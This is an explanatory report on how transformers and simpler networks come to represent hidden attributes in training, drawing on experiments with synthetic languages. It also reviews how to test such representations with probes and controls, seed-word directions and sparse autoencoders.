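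Even when a neuron has only one job, many others may handle the same attribute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons control subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "sleeps" and "sleep". A hand-built table would use one column for the distinction between singular and plural.

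## What small transformers represent when the hidden attributes are known

Many sets of vectors give the same predictions, so theory alone is not enough to predict which set training will produce. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on text from known generators and compared the resulting vectors with the generators' attributes. The results of two of these studies seem to conflict. In one, the vectors reflect the attributes early in training but later lose much of that structure, while in the other they keep five hidden attributes separate until training ends.

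### Strong distinctions come first

For very simple networks, there is an exact theory of the order in which training learns distinctions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. The network receives the name of an item and has to produce its properties. Suppose the training data contain these facts:

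| Property | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into four patterns across the items. The strongest, with a strength of 2.65, has the same value for all four items. The next, at 1.73, separates animals from plants. The last two each have a strength of 1; one separates the canary from the salmon, and the other separates the oak from the rose. The oak and the rose both score zero on the canary–salmon pattern, much as "stone" can fall at the midpoint of a learned gender direction.

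If the weights start out small, the network learns each pattern independently of the others. A pattern's strength a grows from its starting value a₀ to its final value s along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ sets the unit of time. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the common pattern reaches half its final strength at time 1.5, the animal–plant pattern at 2.2 and the two finer patterns at 3.5. When the network has half learned to separate animals from plants, the canary–salmon pattern is at only 7 per cent of its final strength, so the two animals still have nearly the same vector. The spectral theory of co-occurrence predicts a similar order for word2vec.

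These stages depend on the hidden layer. Without one, a network connects items directly to properties and learns every pattern at the same relative speed. Other results match those for word vectors. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with too few hidden units learns only the strongest patterns, and the theory of Saxe and colleagues does not determine the rotation of the hidden coordinates.

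In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) tested whether a transformer learns in the same order. They started with a table of facts that the cognitive scientists Rumelhart and Todd used in 1993, which covers eight living things (two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers) and four relations, such as "can" and "has". They turned the table into 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", and trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to predict the last word. Since "robin can" has three correct endings, "grow", "move" and "fly", the best possible model gives each a probability of one third. Because of this uncertainty, the total loss over the 92 sentences can't fall below about 103.

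The model first learned to use the relation and ignore the item. It learned that words like "fly" and "grow" follow "can", and that "grow" does so more often than "sing", which reduced the total loss to about 194. The relation is the last word before the prediction, so its embedding can affect the output through just two weight matrices. Information about the item must also pass through the attention layer, for a total of four matrices. The loss fell towards its minimum only when the model began to use this longer route.

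Distinctions between items then appeared from broad to fine. Jones and McClelland measured the distance between the model's average predictions for different groups. Plants separated from animals first, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine. The timing closely followed the growth of the corresponding patterns in the data. Stronger patterns rose earlier and more steeply, as in the linear theory, although this model had nonlinear functions, more weight matrices and a different loss from the model in that theory.

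A half-trained model can therefore give a word the typical value of its group. The pine is the only plant in the table without leaves, but the model's probability for "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first because the model had learned what plants have in common. The probability fell only when the model began to separate the pine from the oak. A researcher who tested the model when this probability peaked would have concluded that it had learned the wrong value for the pine.

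The patterns also didn't fully match the categories people would choose. The fifth pattern followed a contrast between red and yellow that occurs in three of the four pairs of items and cuts across the tree of plants and animals. The patterns were closer to the tree when the table marked which facts were true than when it contained the probabilities a language model has to predict.

Most of these measurements concern the model's outputs. Jones and McClelland say that the embeddings developed similarly. They also calculated how similar the eight items' final embeddings were to one another, and compared these similarities with those from ten large pretrained language models. The average correlation was 0.73. That is a strong result for a model trained on 92 sentences, but eight items give only 28 pairs, and the division between plants and animals could account for much of the agreement. We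 also cannot tell from similarities whether the models use the same axes.

### Attributes that fade during training

Items in the Jones and McClelland data share endings. For example, "move" follows both "robin can" and "salmon can", which favors similar representations for the two. Long contexts in real text rarely repeat, so each one usually appears in training with a single next token. If two contexts have different next tokens, and so share no targets, it's less obvious why their vectors should reflect the attributes they share.

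One theory predicts that embeddings should not recover the hidden attributes. It is based on neural collapse, a pattern researchers first found in image classifiers trained until their loss is close to zero. If all labels are equally common, examples with the same label end up with the same vector, and the vectors for different labels end up equally far apart. The vector for cars is then no closer to the vector for trucks than to the vector for dogs.

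*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this prediction on three artificial languages. The simplest has two colours (red and blue) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star). Each context consists of an identification number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the correct next token is the label "red circle". There are eight labels and 800 contexts, 100 for each label. Each identification number occurs only once, so no context repeats. Each colour and shape has three variants, so the word "red" never appears by itself in a context.

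Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final-layer vectors with two reference tables of similarities. One counts shared attributes, and the other records only whether two contexts have the same label. For a red circle, the references are:

| Compared with | Attribute reference | Label reference |
|---|---|---|
| another red circle | 2 | 1 |
| a red square | 1 | 0 |
| a blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| a blue square | 0 | 0 |

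Each vector that matches the attribute reference is the sum of a colour part and a shape part that are at right angles to each other. The step from a red circle to a blue circle is then the same as the step from a red square to a blue square, so colour is linear and separate from shape.

In the label arrangement, these two steps are at right angles to each other, so there is no common colour step. A weighted sum can still compute colour, because it can take any chosen value at each of eight equally distant points. For the same reason, it can compute any other division of the labels into two groups. Colour therefore remains linear after collapse, but this linearity is not specific to colour.

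The researchers trained transformers with one to eight layers and 4 to 64 numbers per vector for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). At epoch 30, the largest model's vectors clearly reflected shared colours and shapes. For some models, the correlation with the attribute reference came close to 1 and then declined, while the correlation with the label reference kept rising.

The two references have a correlation of about 0.71 in this design, so a fully collapsed model would still score about 0.71 on the attribute reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pairs of contexts with different labels. The attribute structure again rose early and weakened later, so the early peak doesn't come only from contexts that share a label.

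Larger models came closer to the attribute reference early on and closer to the label reference at the end. The early structure therefore didn't arise because the models had too few dimensions for eight labels, since the widest models had 64 and eight equally distant points need only seven.

#### Why the structure appears and then weakens

To explain the change, Zhao and colleagues analysed a much simpler model. It adds up the vectors of the words in a context, scales the sum to length 1 and compares the result with a vector for each label. If each attribute has one word, every context for a red circle, red square, red triangle or red star contains the word "red". Each of these contexts pulls the vector for "red" towards the vector for its own label, and every change to the vector for "red" moves all the red contexts together.

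Zhao and colleagues prove that the first training step favours shared attributes. With m contexts per label, the step moves the vector for a red circle towards the label "red circle" with weight 2m + 1, towards each label that shares one attribute with it with weight m, and towards the rest with weight 0. When m is 100, the weights are 201, 100 and 0. The identification number adds only 1 to the weight of 201, because it occurs in a single context.

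Later, training can use the identification numbers. Each one belongs to a single context, so training can use it to move that context's vector to the position where its own loss is lowest, without affecting any other vector. Suppose the context and label vectors all have length 1 and their average is zero. In the attribute arrangement, a red circle's vector gives a score of 1 to its own label, 0.2 to labels that share one attribute and −0.6 to the others. In the collapsed arrangement, its own label still scores 1 and all seven others score −0.14, so the gap between the correct label and the closest wrong ones is larger.

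Collapse lowers the loss only slightly once the model has learned the task. If the model multiplies all the scores by ten before applying softmax, the loss is about 0.0013 in the attribute arrangement and 0.00008 after collapse. A training run that stopped at a loss of 0.01 would do little to move the model away from the attribute arrangement.

The proof of the late stage assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and both proofs fix the label vectors in advance. In simulations, the same two stages appeared when the label vectors could also change. Without the scaling to length 1, however, the simple model keeps its attribute structure to the end of training. Whether attributes fade can therefore depend on a detail of the architecture as well as on the text.

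#### More complex languages and other layers

Sentences in the second language have a subject, a verb and an optional string of adjectives. The subject's class and the verb's class together determine the object's class, roughly as "the cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". There are ten classes of each, and some verb classes are much more common than others. Attribute structure again appeared early and then weakened, and wider models changed more. Some similarities between different labels remained at the end, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the unequal frequencies of the verb classes.

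In the third language, brackets mark how a sentence divides into nested phrases. The next token must belong to the same category as one particular earlier token, which the model has to find using the phrase structure. The attribute structure peaked later than in the other languages and was still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs. Models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider ones. This language has 16 labels, and 16 equally distant points need 15 dimensions, so a model with 8 dimensions cannot collapse completely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harder grammar may also favour simpler representations.

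Measuring only the final layer can also exaggerate how much attribute structure the model has lost. In the colour-and-shape language, attribute structure could remain in the early and middle layers after the final layer became more organised by label. In the other two languages, the upper layers often contained both kinds of structure.

These results all come from models that saw the same data thousands of times. Language models usually see most of their training text about once, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether attributes fade under those conditions. Their models also made only one prediction per sentence, whereas an ordinary language model predicts every token, including those after short, common openings with many possible continuations.

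Im and colleagues provide a partial comparison with natural text. They trained a three-layer attention-only transformer on TinyStories with a small learning rate. After 30 epochs, its weights still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the weights that their theory of early training predicts from the corpus statistics. The structure in these weights captured both grammar and meaning. But 30 epochs is much less repetition than 10,000, and they compared weights rather than context vectors.

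### Five attributes hidden in each token

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used a generator in which five hidden processes, called factors, run in parallel. At each step, three of them each produce a number from 0 to 2, and the other two each produce a number from 0 to 3. These five numbers are the token's attributes. The generator converts each combination into a single token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a marker for the start of a sequence. Token 347, for example, stands for (2, 1, 2, 0, 3). The model receives only the token, just as it would receive "girl" and not a list of attributes.

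To predict the next token, the model has to keep track of what the earlier tokens reveal about each process. It can do this with either a joint or a factored representation. Suppose a text gives some evidence about a person's gender and age. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations (woman, girl, man and boy), which takes three numbers because the probabilities must add up to 1. A factored representation stores one probability for gender and one for age, which takes two numbers. It loses no information if gender and age are independent given the text.

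The difference grows quickly with the number of factors. The model can describe the state of each of the five processes with three numbers, two of which can vary freely. A factored representation therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

#### Independent factors

The main model had four layers and 120 numbers per vector. Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in its final-layer vectors. The expected count was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The actual count was about 100 before training and settled at 11.

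Models with 480 dimensions also learned the factored form, even though they had ample room for the complete joint representation. The result from the 120-dimension model alone might have reflected a lack of space, because a model of that size could not have held the joint representation.

A linear regression recovered the state of each factor accurately from the vectors. To see whether the factors were also separate, the researchers generated sequences in which only one factor varied and found the directions in which the vectors moved. The dimensions needed for each of the five factors added up to 14, and all five together needed 12, so the factors overlapped only slightly. The researchers also measured the angles between factors, because two directions can span two dimensions without being perpendicular. For all ten pairs of factors, the two main directions of one factor became nearly perpendicular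 to those of the other.

In this report's terms, the five attributes were decodable, linear and approximately separate. The experiment did not test whether they were aligned with the axes.

The same separation appeared in the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the tokens. The trained embedding table had about 12 dimensions of noticeable size, the number needed to give each attribute its own part of the space. Three equally distant values need two dimensions and four need three, so three attributes with three values and two with four need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The main components grouped the tokens by their hidden numbers, and none of this was present before training. In this case, next-token prediction turned 432 unrelated rows into approximate sums of five attribute vectors. Each attribute still took up two or three dimensions rather than a single column.

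#### Dependent and inseparable factors

A factored representation can work even when the factors are not independent. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the factors in a chain, so that what one factor produced affected how the next behaved. Because each token reveals what every factor has produced, the model can still update its estimate for each factor separately. The final-layer vectors again settled at about 10 dimensions.

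The researchers then made the factors inseparable by replacing some tokens at random. If the four person words are equally likely and the generator replaces half of all tokens with a random one of the four, then after seeing "girl" the model should give a probability of 0.625 to the person being female and young, and 0.125 to each other combination. The probability of female is then 0.75, as is the probability of young. A factored representation would multiply these and get 0.5625 for female and young, because it treats gender and age as independent even though random replacement makes both unreliable together.

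At every noise level tested, from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the models first moved to a factored representation of about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to it with up to 5 per cent noise, but with 10 per cent or more they later added dimensions and improved their predictions. Even then, the spread of variance across dimensions resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

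Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factored representations. The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. Each factor may improve predictions more than the correlations between factors do, so networks would learn the factors first. The experiment doesn't rule this out. The preference also isn't unique to transformers. Simple recurrent networks with 32 dimensions gave almost the same result, although those with 64 dimensions used about 16 of them.

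### Why colour fades and the five factors do not

Both studies measured the final layer and found attributes early in training. Their results differ at the end of training, probably because the models had to predict different things.

| | Jones and McClelland | Zhao and colleagues, colours and shapes | Shai and colleagues, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can follow a context | several words, some shared with other items | one label | many tokens, with probabilities that depend on all five factors |
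| Lowest possible loss | above zero | zero | above zero |
| Data | 92 sentences, up to 50,000 epochs | 800 contexts, 10,000 epochs | sequences of 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 432 |
| End of training | predictions reflect shared properties | labels nearly equally distant | factors nearly perpendicular |

In the colour-and-shape language, the next token is certain. Once the model gives the right label the highest score, it can reduce its loss further only by pushing all the wrong labels away. Colour helps the model find the right label, but the final arrangement of the labels doesn't have to reflect it.

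In the five-factor language, the next token is always uncertain, so the model has to match the probabilities of all possible tokens. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of five terms, one for each factor. Similar estimates of a factor lead to similar predictions, so vectors that reflect the factors are still useful in the best possible model.

The colour-and-shape model also had more opportunity to memorise, because it could learn a separate correction for each of 800 identification numbers. In the other language, five tokens can form about 15 trillion different contexts, far too many to store one at a time.

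The number of training steps cannot explain the difference by itself. The models in the colour-and-shape experiment received 10,000 updates, one per epoch, while Shai and colleagues found separate factors in an embedding table after 500,000. Repetition cannot explain it by itself either, because the Jones and McClelland model saw its 92 sentences up to 50,000 times and its predictions still moved towards the patterns in the data. Those items shared endings, which a model must reproduce to reach the lowest loss.

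No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time. A direct test would add to the colour-and-shape language some next tokens that can follow any red context. If colour fades because of a lack of shared targets, colour should then persist longer.

Whether a vector represents an attribute also depends on the layer. The embeddings in the five-factor model contained the attributes because each token always stands for the same five values. In the colour-and-shape language, "dark red" always stands for red, so its embedding could represent colour even if the final vector for the whole context does not.

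### An attribute that only a context can have

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies truth, which is an attribute of a whole statement rather than of any word in it. "Paris" has the same embedding in a true statement about the capital of France and in a false one about the capital of Italy, so the embedding table cannot contain this attribute.

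Their generator produces four tokens: a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer. With probability ρ, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that recognises that the first answer is wrong can therefore expect the second to be random too. When there are many possible answers, this knowledge lowers the loss on the last token by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

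Representing truth improves the model's predictions whether half or 99 per cent of the sequences are true, but the reduction is 0.69 in the first case and only 0.056 in the second.

With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches, but it still predicted a correct second answer after a false first one. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, at about the same time as the model became less confident after false answers. The delay makes sense because a model must memorise the correct answers before it can distinguish false ones, and making that distinction then improves its predictions only slightly. The separation appeared later when false sequences were rarer. When there were none, it was absent from the fully trained model.

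The linear probe could separate true statements from false ones only after the model had normalised the vectors. A subject and its correct answer had roughly opposite values on the most important component of the embeddings, so these values nearly cancelled when the attention layer averaged them. In a simplified version, true statements have the vector (0, 1) and false ones have either (2, 1) or (−2, 1). No weighted sum can separate true from false here, because the true point lies halfway between the false ones. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true one at (0, 1) but changes the false ones to (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45), so the second number alone separates them.

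Ravfogel and colleagues also found that in a collection of ordinary news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, putting two false sentences before a statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than putting two true ones. Moving the model's vectors along the direction from false to true tended to make the correct answer more likely again, so the model was using information along that direction. They do not claim that large models compute truth in the same way as the small one.

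### Gender, age and animacy

There seems to be no published experiment that trained a transformer on text generated from gender, age and animacy. The closest match for gender and age is *The Echoes of the 'I'* (2024), which used a word2vec-style model to train 100-dimensional vectors on real posts from VK, a Russian social network where users state their gender and age. Before training, the researchers replaced every singular first-person pronoun with a token for the user's gender and age, so that "I" from a woman of 20 and "I" from a man of 50 became different tokens.

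The model had no information about which tokens shared a gender or an age, but the first principal component of the new tokens' vectors corresponded to gender. Age took up two components, one for younger and one for older authors, much as the vectors for "child", "adult" and "pensioner" needed two dimensions.

Of the generated languages, the five-factor one is the most similar to a table of person words, because each token is a fixed combination of values. But it is much tidier than real vocabulary. Each of the 432 combinations has a token, every token has a value for every attribute, and all five attributes affect every prediction. A language that included "stone" would have gaps in the gender and age columns, and none of these transformer experiments tested how a model fills such gaps.

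## How to test whether an attribute has been recovered

Experiments with known generators use probes, angles and counts of dimensions to find out which attributes a model has learned. With a small vocabulary, these tests can give impressive results even for vectors that contain no information from any text. Suppose "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" still have the random vectors they started with, each with 300 numbers. Common tests would give roughly these results:

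| Property of gender | Common test | Result for random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable or linear | Fit a probe to the four words | 100 per cent accuracy |
| Shared direction | Solve "man is to woman as boy is to …" | Always "girl", if words in the question can't be answers |
| Separate from age | Measure the angle between the average gender step and the average age step | About 90 degrees |
| Aligned with an axis | Look for coordinates that split female from male words | About 100 of the 300 |
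| Stable across runs | Rotate one run's vectors to fit another's | Nearly perfect match |

Each test therefore needs a version that random vectors would fail.

### How many labellings a plane can separate

A linear probe for gender looks for a plane with the female words on one side and the male words on the other. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible two-way labellings of a set of points a plane can separate. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the formula for planes through the origin. A probe also fits a constant, so its plane can lie anywhere, which has the same effect on the count as one extra dimension, according to *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023). For m points in n dimensions, the number of separable labellings is then

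2 [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to n + 1 points.

For 20 words with 10 numbers each, the formula gives 709,044 separable labellings out of a possible 1,048,576, or 67.6 per cent. If we invented an attribute by tossing a coin for each word, we would have about a two in three chance of finding a plane that separates its values perfectly. With 11 words or fewer, we would always find one. The proportion of separable labellings is exactly half for 22 words and 0.17 per cent for 40. For vectors of 300 numbers, it falls to half at 602 words.

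In two dimensions, a plane is a line, and it can separate every labelling of the four person words except gender times age and its reverse, which is 14 of the 16. Elman's network had 29 words and 150 hidden units, so if the averaged vectors were in general position, a probe could have fitted any attribute.

Learned vectors may be more orderly than points in general position, in which case fewer of their labellings are separable, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. Eight words at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three attributes, have 104 separable labellings, compared with 128 for eight points in general position. The formula gives an upper limit for any arrangement, as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) explains, so it may overstate the risk of a meaningless fit but can't understate it.

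### Controls for probes

The first remedy is to test the probe on words it has not seen, but this works only if there are enough of them. A probe that guesses at random on five new words gets them all right one time in 32. If we test ten meaningless attributes this way, there is a 27 per cent chance of a perfect score on at least one.

With contextual representations, we have to split the data by word rather than by sentence. If "girl" appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise its label and apply it to new sentences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies the same rule to sequences of two and three tokens, so no test sequence appears in the training set, although its individual tokens do.

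Synthetic corpora often need a stricter split. If "girl" and "schoolgirl" have the same attributes and occur in the same contexts, their vectors may be nearly identical. A probe trained on one will succeed on the other for any attribute that gives them the same label, even a meaningless one. A better test is to leave out every word for young females, train the probe on the other three combinations of age and gender, and check whether it labels the missing words as female. Success would show that gender has the same effect on the vectors of children and adults.

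A second check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real attribute minus its accuracy on random labels. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted the evidence given to 13 language models into three classes with 69 to 91 per cent accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which is chance.

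Tests with random labels can give misleading results if the same words appear in training and testing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. The paper argues that this need not indicate a flaw in the probe, since a representation that identifies each word also contains whatever label the word was assigned. On unseen words, accuracy on random labels should fall to chance.

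A third check is to run the probe on a model with random weights. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted linear maps that made distances between a model's vectors match distances between speech sounds or word meanings. For vowels, the rank correlation was 0.75 in a trained speech model and 0.2 in an untrained one. For nouns, trained speech models scored only about 0.1, and models trained on music or environmental sounds did about as well. Most of the noun correlation probably came from how the words sounded, since nouns with related meanings can also sound alike, as "dog" and "hunting dog" do. A comparison with only an untrained model would have missed this. For a text model, the equivalent check is to measure how well word frequency or spelling predicts the attribute.

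A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the attribute is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

### Steps, angles and single coordinates

Even with four words, we can test for a shared direction by comparing the step from "man" to "woman" with the step from "boy" to "girl". The cosine between the two steps is close to 0 for random vectors and exactly 1 if gender and age each add their own vector to the embedding. With more pairs, we can average the steps from some of them and see how well the average predicts the others.

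Analogy tests are less direct. Standard software excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, so if the vocabulary has only four words, only one answer is left. Scores also depend on the coordinates in which words are compared. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2021) rewrote 300-number word vectors as combinations of a few named words and grammatical categories. "Carbon", for example, became 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil" and 18 smaller or negative terms. With about 127 terms per word, accuracy on analogies fell from 88 to 50 per cent. When Templeton converted the same representations back to ordinary vectors, accuracy was 83 per cent, so most of the loss came from comparing words in the new coordinates.

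For separateness, we can average the two gender steps and the two age steps and measure the angle between the averages. Their dot product is

¼ (|woman − boy|² − |man − girl|²),

so they are perpendicular whenever "woman" is as far from "boy" as "man" is from "girl". This is approximately true of random vectors with many dimensions, where all distances are similar. A right angle is therefore informative only if we already know that the two gender steps are parallel, and the two age steps as well. Using one step of each kind creates a different problem. The steps from "man" to "woman" and from "man" to "boy" share a starting point, so in random vectors they are about 60 degrees apart. A model's predictions don't fix these angles in any case, so the result applies to a particular set of vectors.

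We can test whether an attribute lines up with an axis by scoring each coordinate separately. With two female and two male words, a coordinate of random vectors has a one in three chance of putting both female words on the same side of both male words. The famous component 126 had opposite signs for three male and three female words, which is not very surprising, because about nine of 300 random coordinates would do the same. With ten female and ten male words, the chance that any of 300 random coordinates separates them is only 0.3 per cent. We can also rotate the whole table at random many times and record the best coordinate's score each time. If the original coordinates do no better, there is no evidence that the axes are special.

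When we compare two runs, we should also fit a linear map between their vectors using some of the words and test it on the rest, because a linear map can usually turn one set of vectors into any other if there are no more words than dimensions.

### Directions from seed words and human ratings

Many attributes, such as danger or size, come in degrees. To find a direction d for danger, researchers usually take seed pairs of opposites, such as "safe" and "dangerous", and average the differences between their vectors. A word with vector a then gets the score a · d / |d|.

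Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, compared this method with fitting a direction to people's ratings. If w is a word's vector and y its rating, the second method looks for a vector f that makes

w · f ≈ c y + b

for constants c and b. They also combined the two methods by adding the seed words with extreme ratings and penalising directions that differed from the seed direction. The data were ratings of words in nine categories, such as animals, clothing and professions, with about 50 words in most categories. They fitted each direction to four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest.

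Each score below is the proportion of word pairs that a direction orders the same way people do, averaged over many combinations of category and attribute. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and word frequency alone scored 0.58. GloVe vectors come from word co-occurrences, while the BERT and RoBERTa vectors are averages of contextual representations.

| Method | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
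| Seed pairs | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Seed pairs alone worked well for gender, scoring 0.87 for first names and 0.85 for professions, and adding ratings raised these scores by at most 0.01. Seed pairs alone failed for the speed of sports, where adding ratings raised the score from 0.46 to 0.78. In the 20% of cases where seed pairs did worst, adding ratings improved results by an average of 27.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points in the 20% where they did best.

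Ratings alone did badly partly because there were too few rated words to determine a direction. When Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings so that each word had another word's score, they could still find a direction that fit the scores perfectly in every case, as we would expect with 50 words and 300 numbers per vector. But too few words can't be the whole explanation. Even when 1,160 words were rated for complexity, ratings alone scored only 0.59 with GloVe vectors, below both word frequency (0.65) and seed pairs (0.74).

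Later work shows that fitting a direction to labels can succeed when every attribute is linear by design. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial vectors by adding up known directions, and probes trained on labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974 (a score of 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms). Labels may still pick out the wrong attribute in real vectors, where attributes overlap. For example, the direction for the start of a person's career predicted birth year better than the direction for birth year did.

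### Variance, independence and sparsity

Seed pairs and probes require a researcher to name the attribute first. Other methods choose directions without labels, but each needs an assumption about what makes a direction special. If that assumption doesn't fit the generator, the method can return directions that match none of the generator's attributes.

Principal component analysis chooses directions by variance, so it finds gender and age only if their directions are perpendicular, the two attributes are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and the words vary more along one direction than the other.

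Independent component analysis searches for directions whose values are statistically independent. It first rescales the vectors so that the words spread equally in all directions, which turns any shear into a rotation. It then finds the rotation that makes the values on each coordinate least like a bell curve. One measure of this is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve. With the four person words, each coordinate has a kurtosis of 1 when the axes are gender and age, 1.92 after the 37-degree rotation used earlier, and 2 after a 45-degree rotation. The method can therefore find the gender and age axes when principal component analysis can't distinguish between these rotations, but it doesn't determine the axes' names, order or signs.

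Independence is a strong assumption for a vocabulary. Gender and age aren't independent if there are three words like "woman" and "boy" for every word like "man" and "girl". Independence also isn't enough to identify the attributes if the vectors contain a third direction for gender times age. Any two of the three determine the third, so age could just as well be the product of the other two. It isn't enough for normally distributed attributes either, because two independent ones look the same after any rotation.

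Sparse autoencoders assume that each vector combines a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. An encoder turns the vector h into a list of mostly zero activations z, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative or small activations to zero. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ while limiting how many features are active. A penalty can enforce this limit, or, in a TopK autoencoder, only the k largest activations are kept.

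This assumption doesn't necessarily favour attributes. With four features, an autoencoder can describe each person word by two of "female", "male", "adult" and "young", or it can give each word its own feature, which is sparser. For the 432 tokens with five hidden attributes, 17 features could cover every attribute value, with five active for each token. But 432 features would allow one per token, so the features we find depend on how many we allow.

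*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses an older theorem to explain when sparsity does determine the features. The main requirement is that no vector can be a combination of k features in two different ways. If this holds and the vectors are varied enough, any two sets of features that fit them exactly are the same, apart from order and scale. The person words violate this requirement if "male" and "female" are opposite directions, and "young" and "adult" are too, because equal amounts of either pair cancel to zero.

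### Sparse autoencoders and known features

Researchers can test these methods on vectors they build from features they have chosen. Song and colleagues generated eight-dimensional vectors, each mixing three of 16 features. A TopK autoencoder learned directions with an average cosine of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary autoencoder. The 0.63 overstates how much the ordinary autoencoder recovered, because in eight dimensions even unrelated directions match fairly well once the best pairing is chosen.

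Recovering features is harder in larger problems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 features, with about 20 active in each vector. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. All four still accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the vectors, mainly by learning the most common features, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a rare attribute.

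SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some can be active only when a more general feature is active, just as a noun has a gender only if it is animate. The best autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for the labelled probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features because real models probably contain more features than an autoencoder can represent. One type of autoencoder reconstructed the vectors best but was poor at finding the true features. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier evidence that autoencoders merge correlated features.

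Other methods can do better when the features are sparse and independent. An algorithm in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions when each vector combined three features chosen at random. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and simulations that standard autoencoders generally can't recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. Gender and age are not sparse in a vocabulary of people, because they apply to every word in it.

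These tests skip the language model and build the vectors directly, so they show only whether a method can find features that are known to be there. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) comes closer to the full problem. It trained two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, then trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of the network. Nouns, verbs and other parts of speech formed visible clusters that occupied different numbers of dimensions. Each part of speech therefore needed a different k, but a TopK autoencoder has to use the same k for every vector.

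### Whether different runs find the same features

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so researchers often check whether autoencoders trained from different random starting values learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of 32,000 in the smaller Pythia 160M. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

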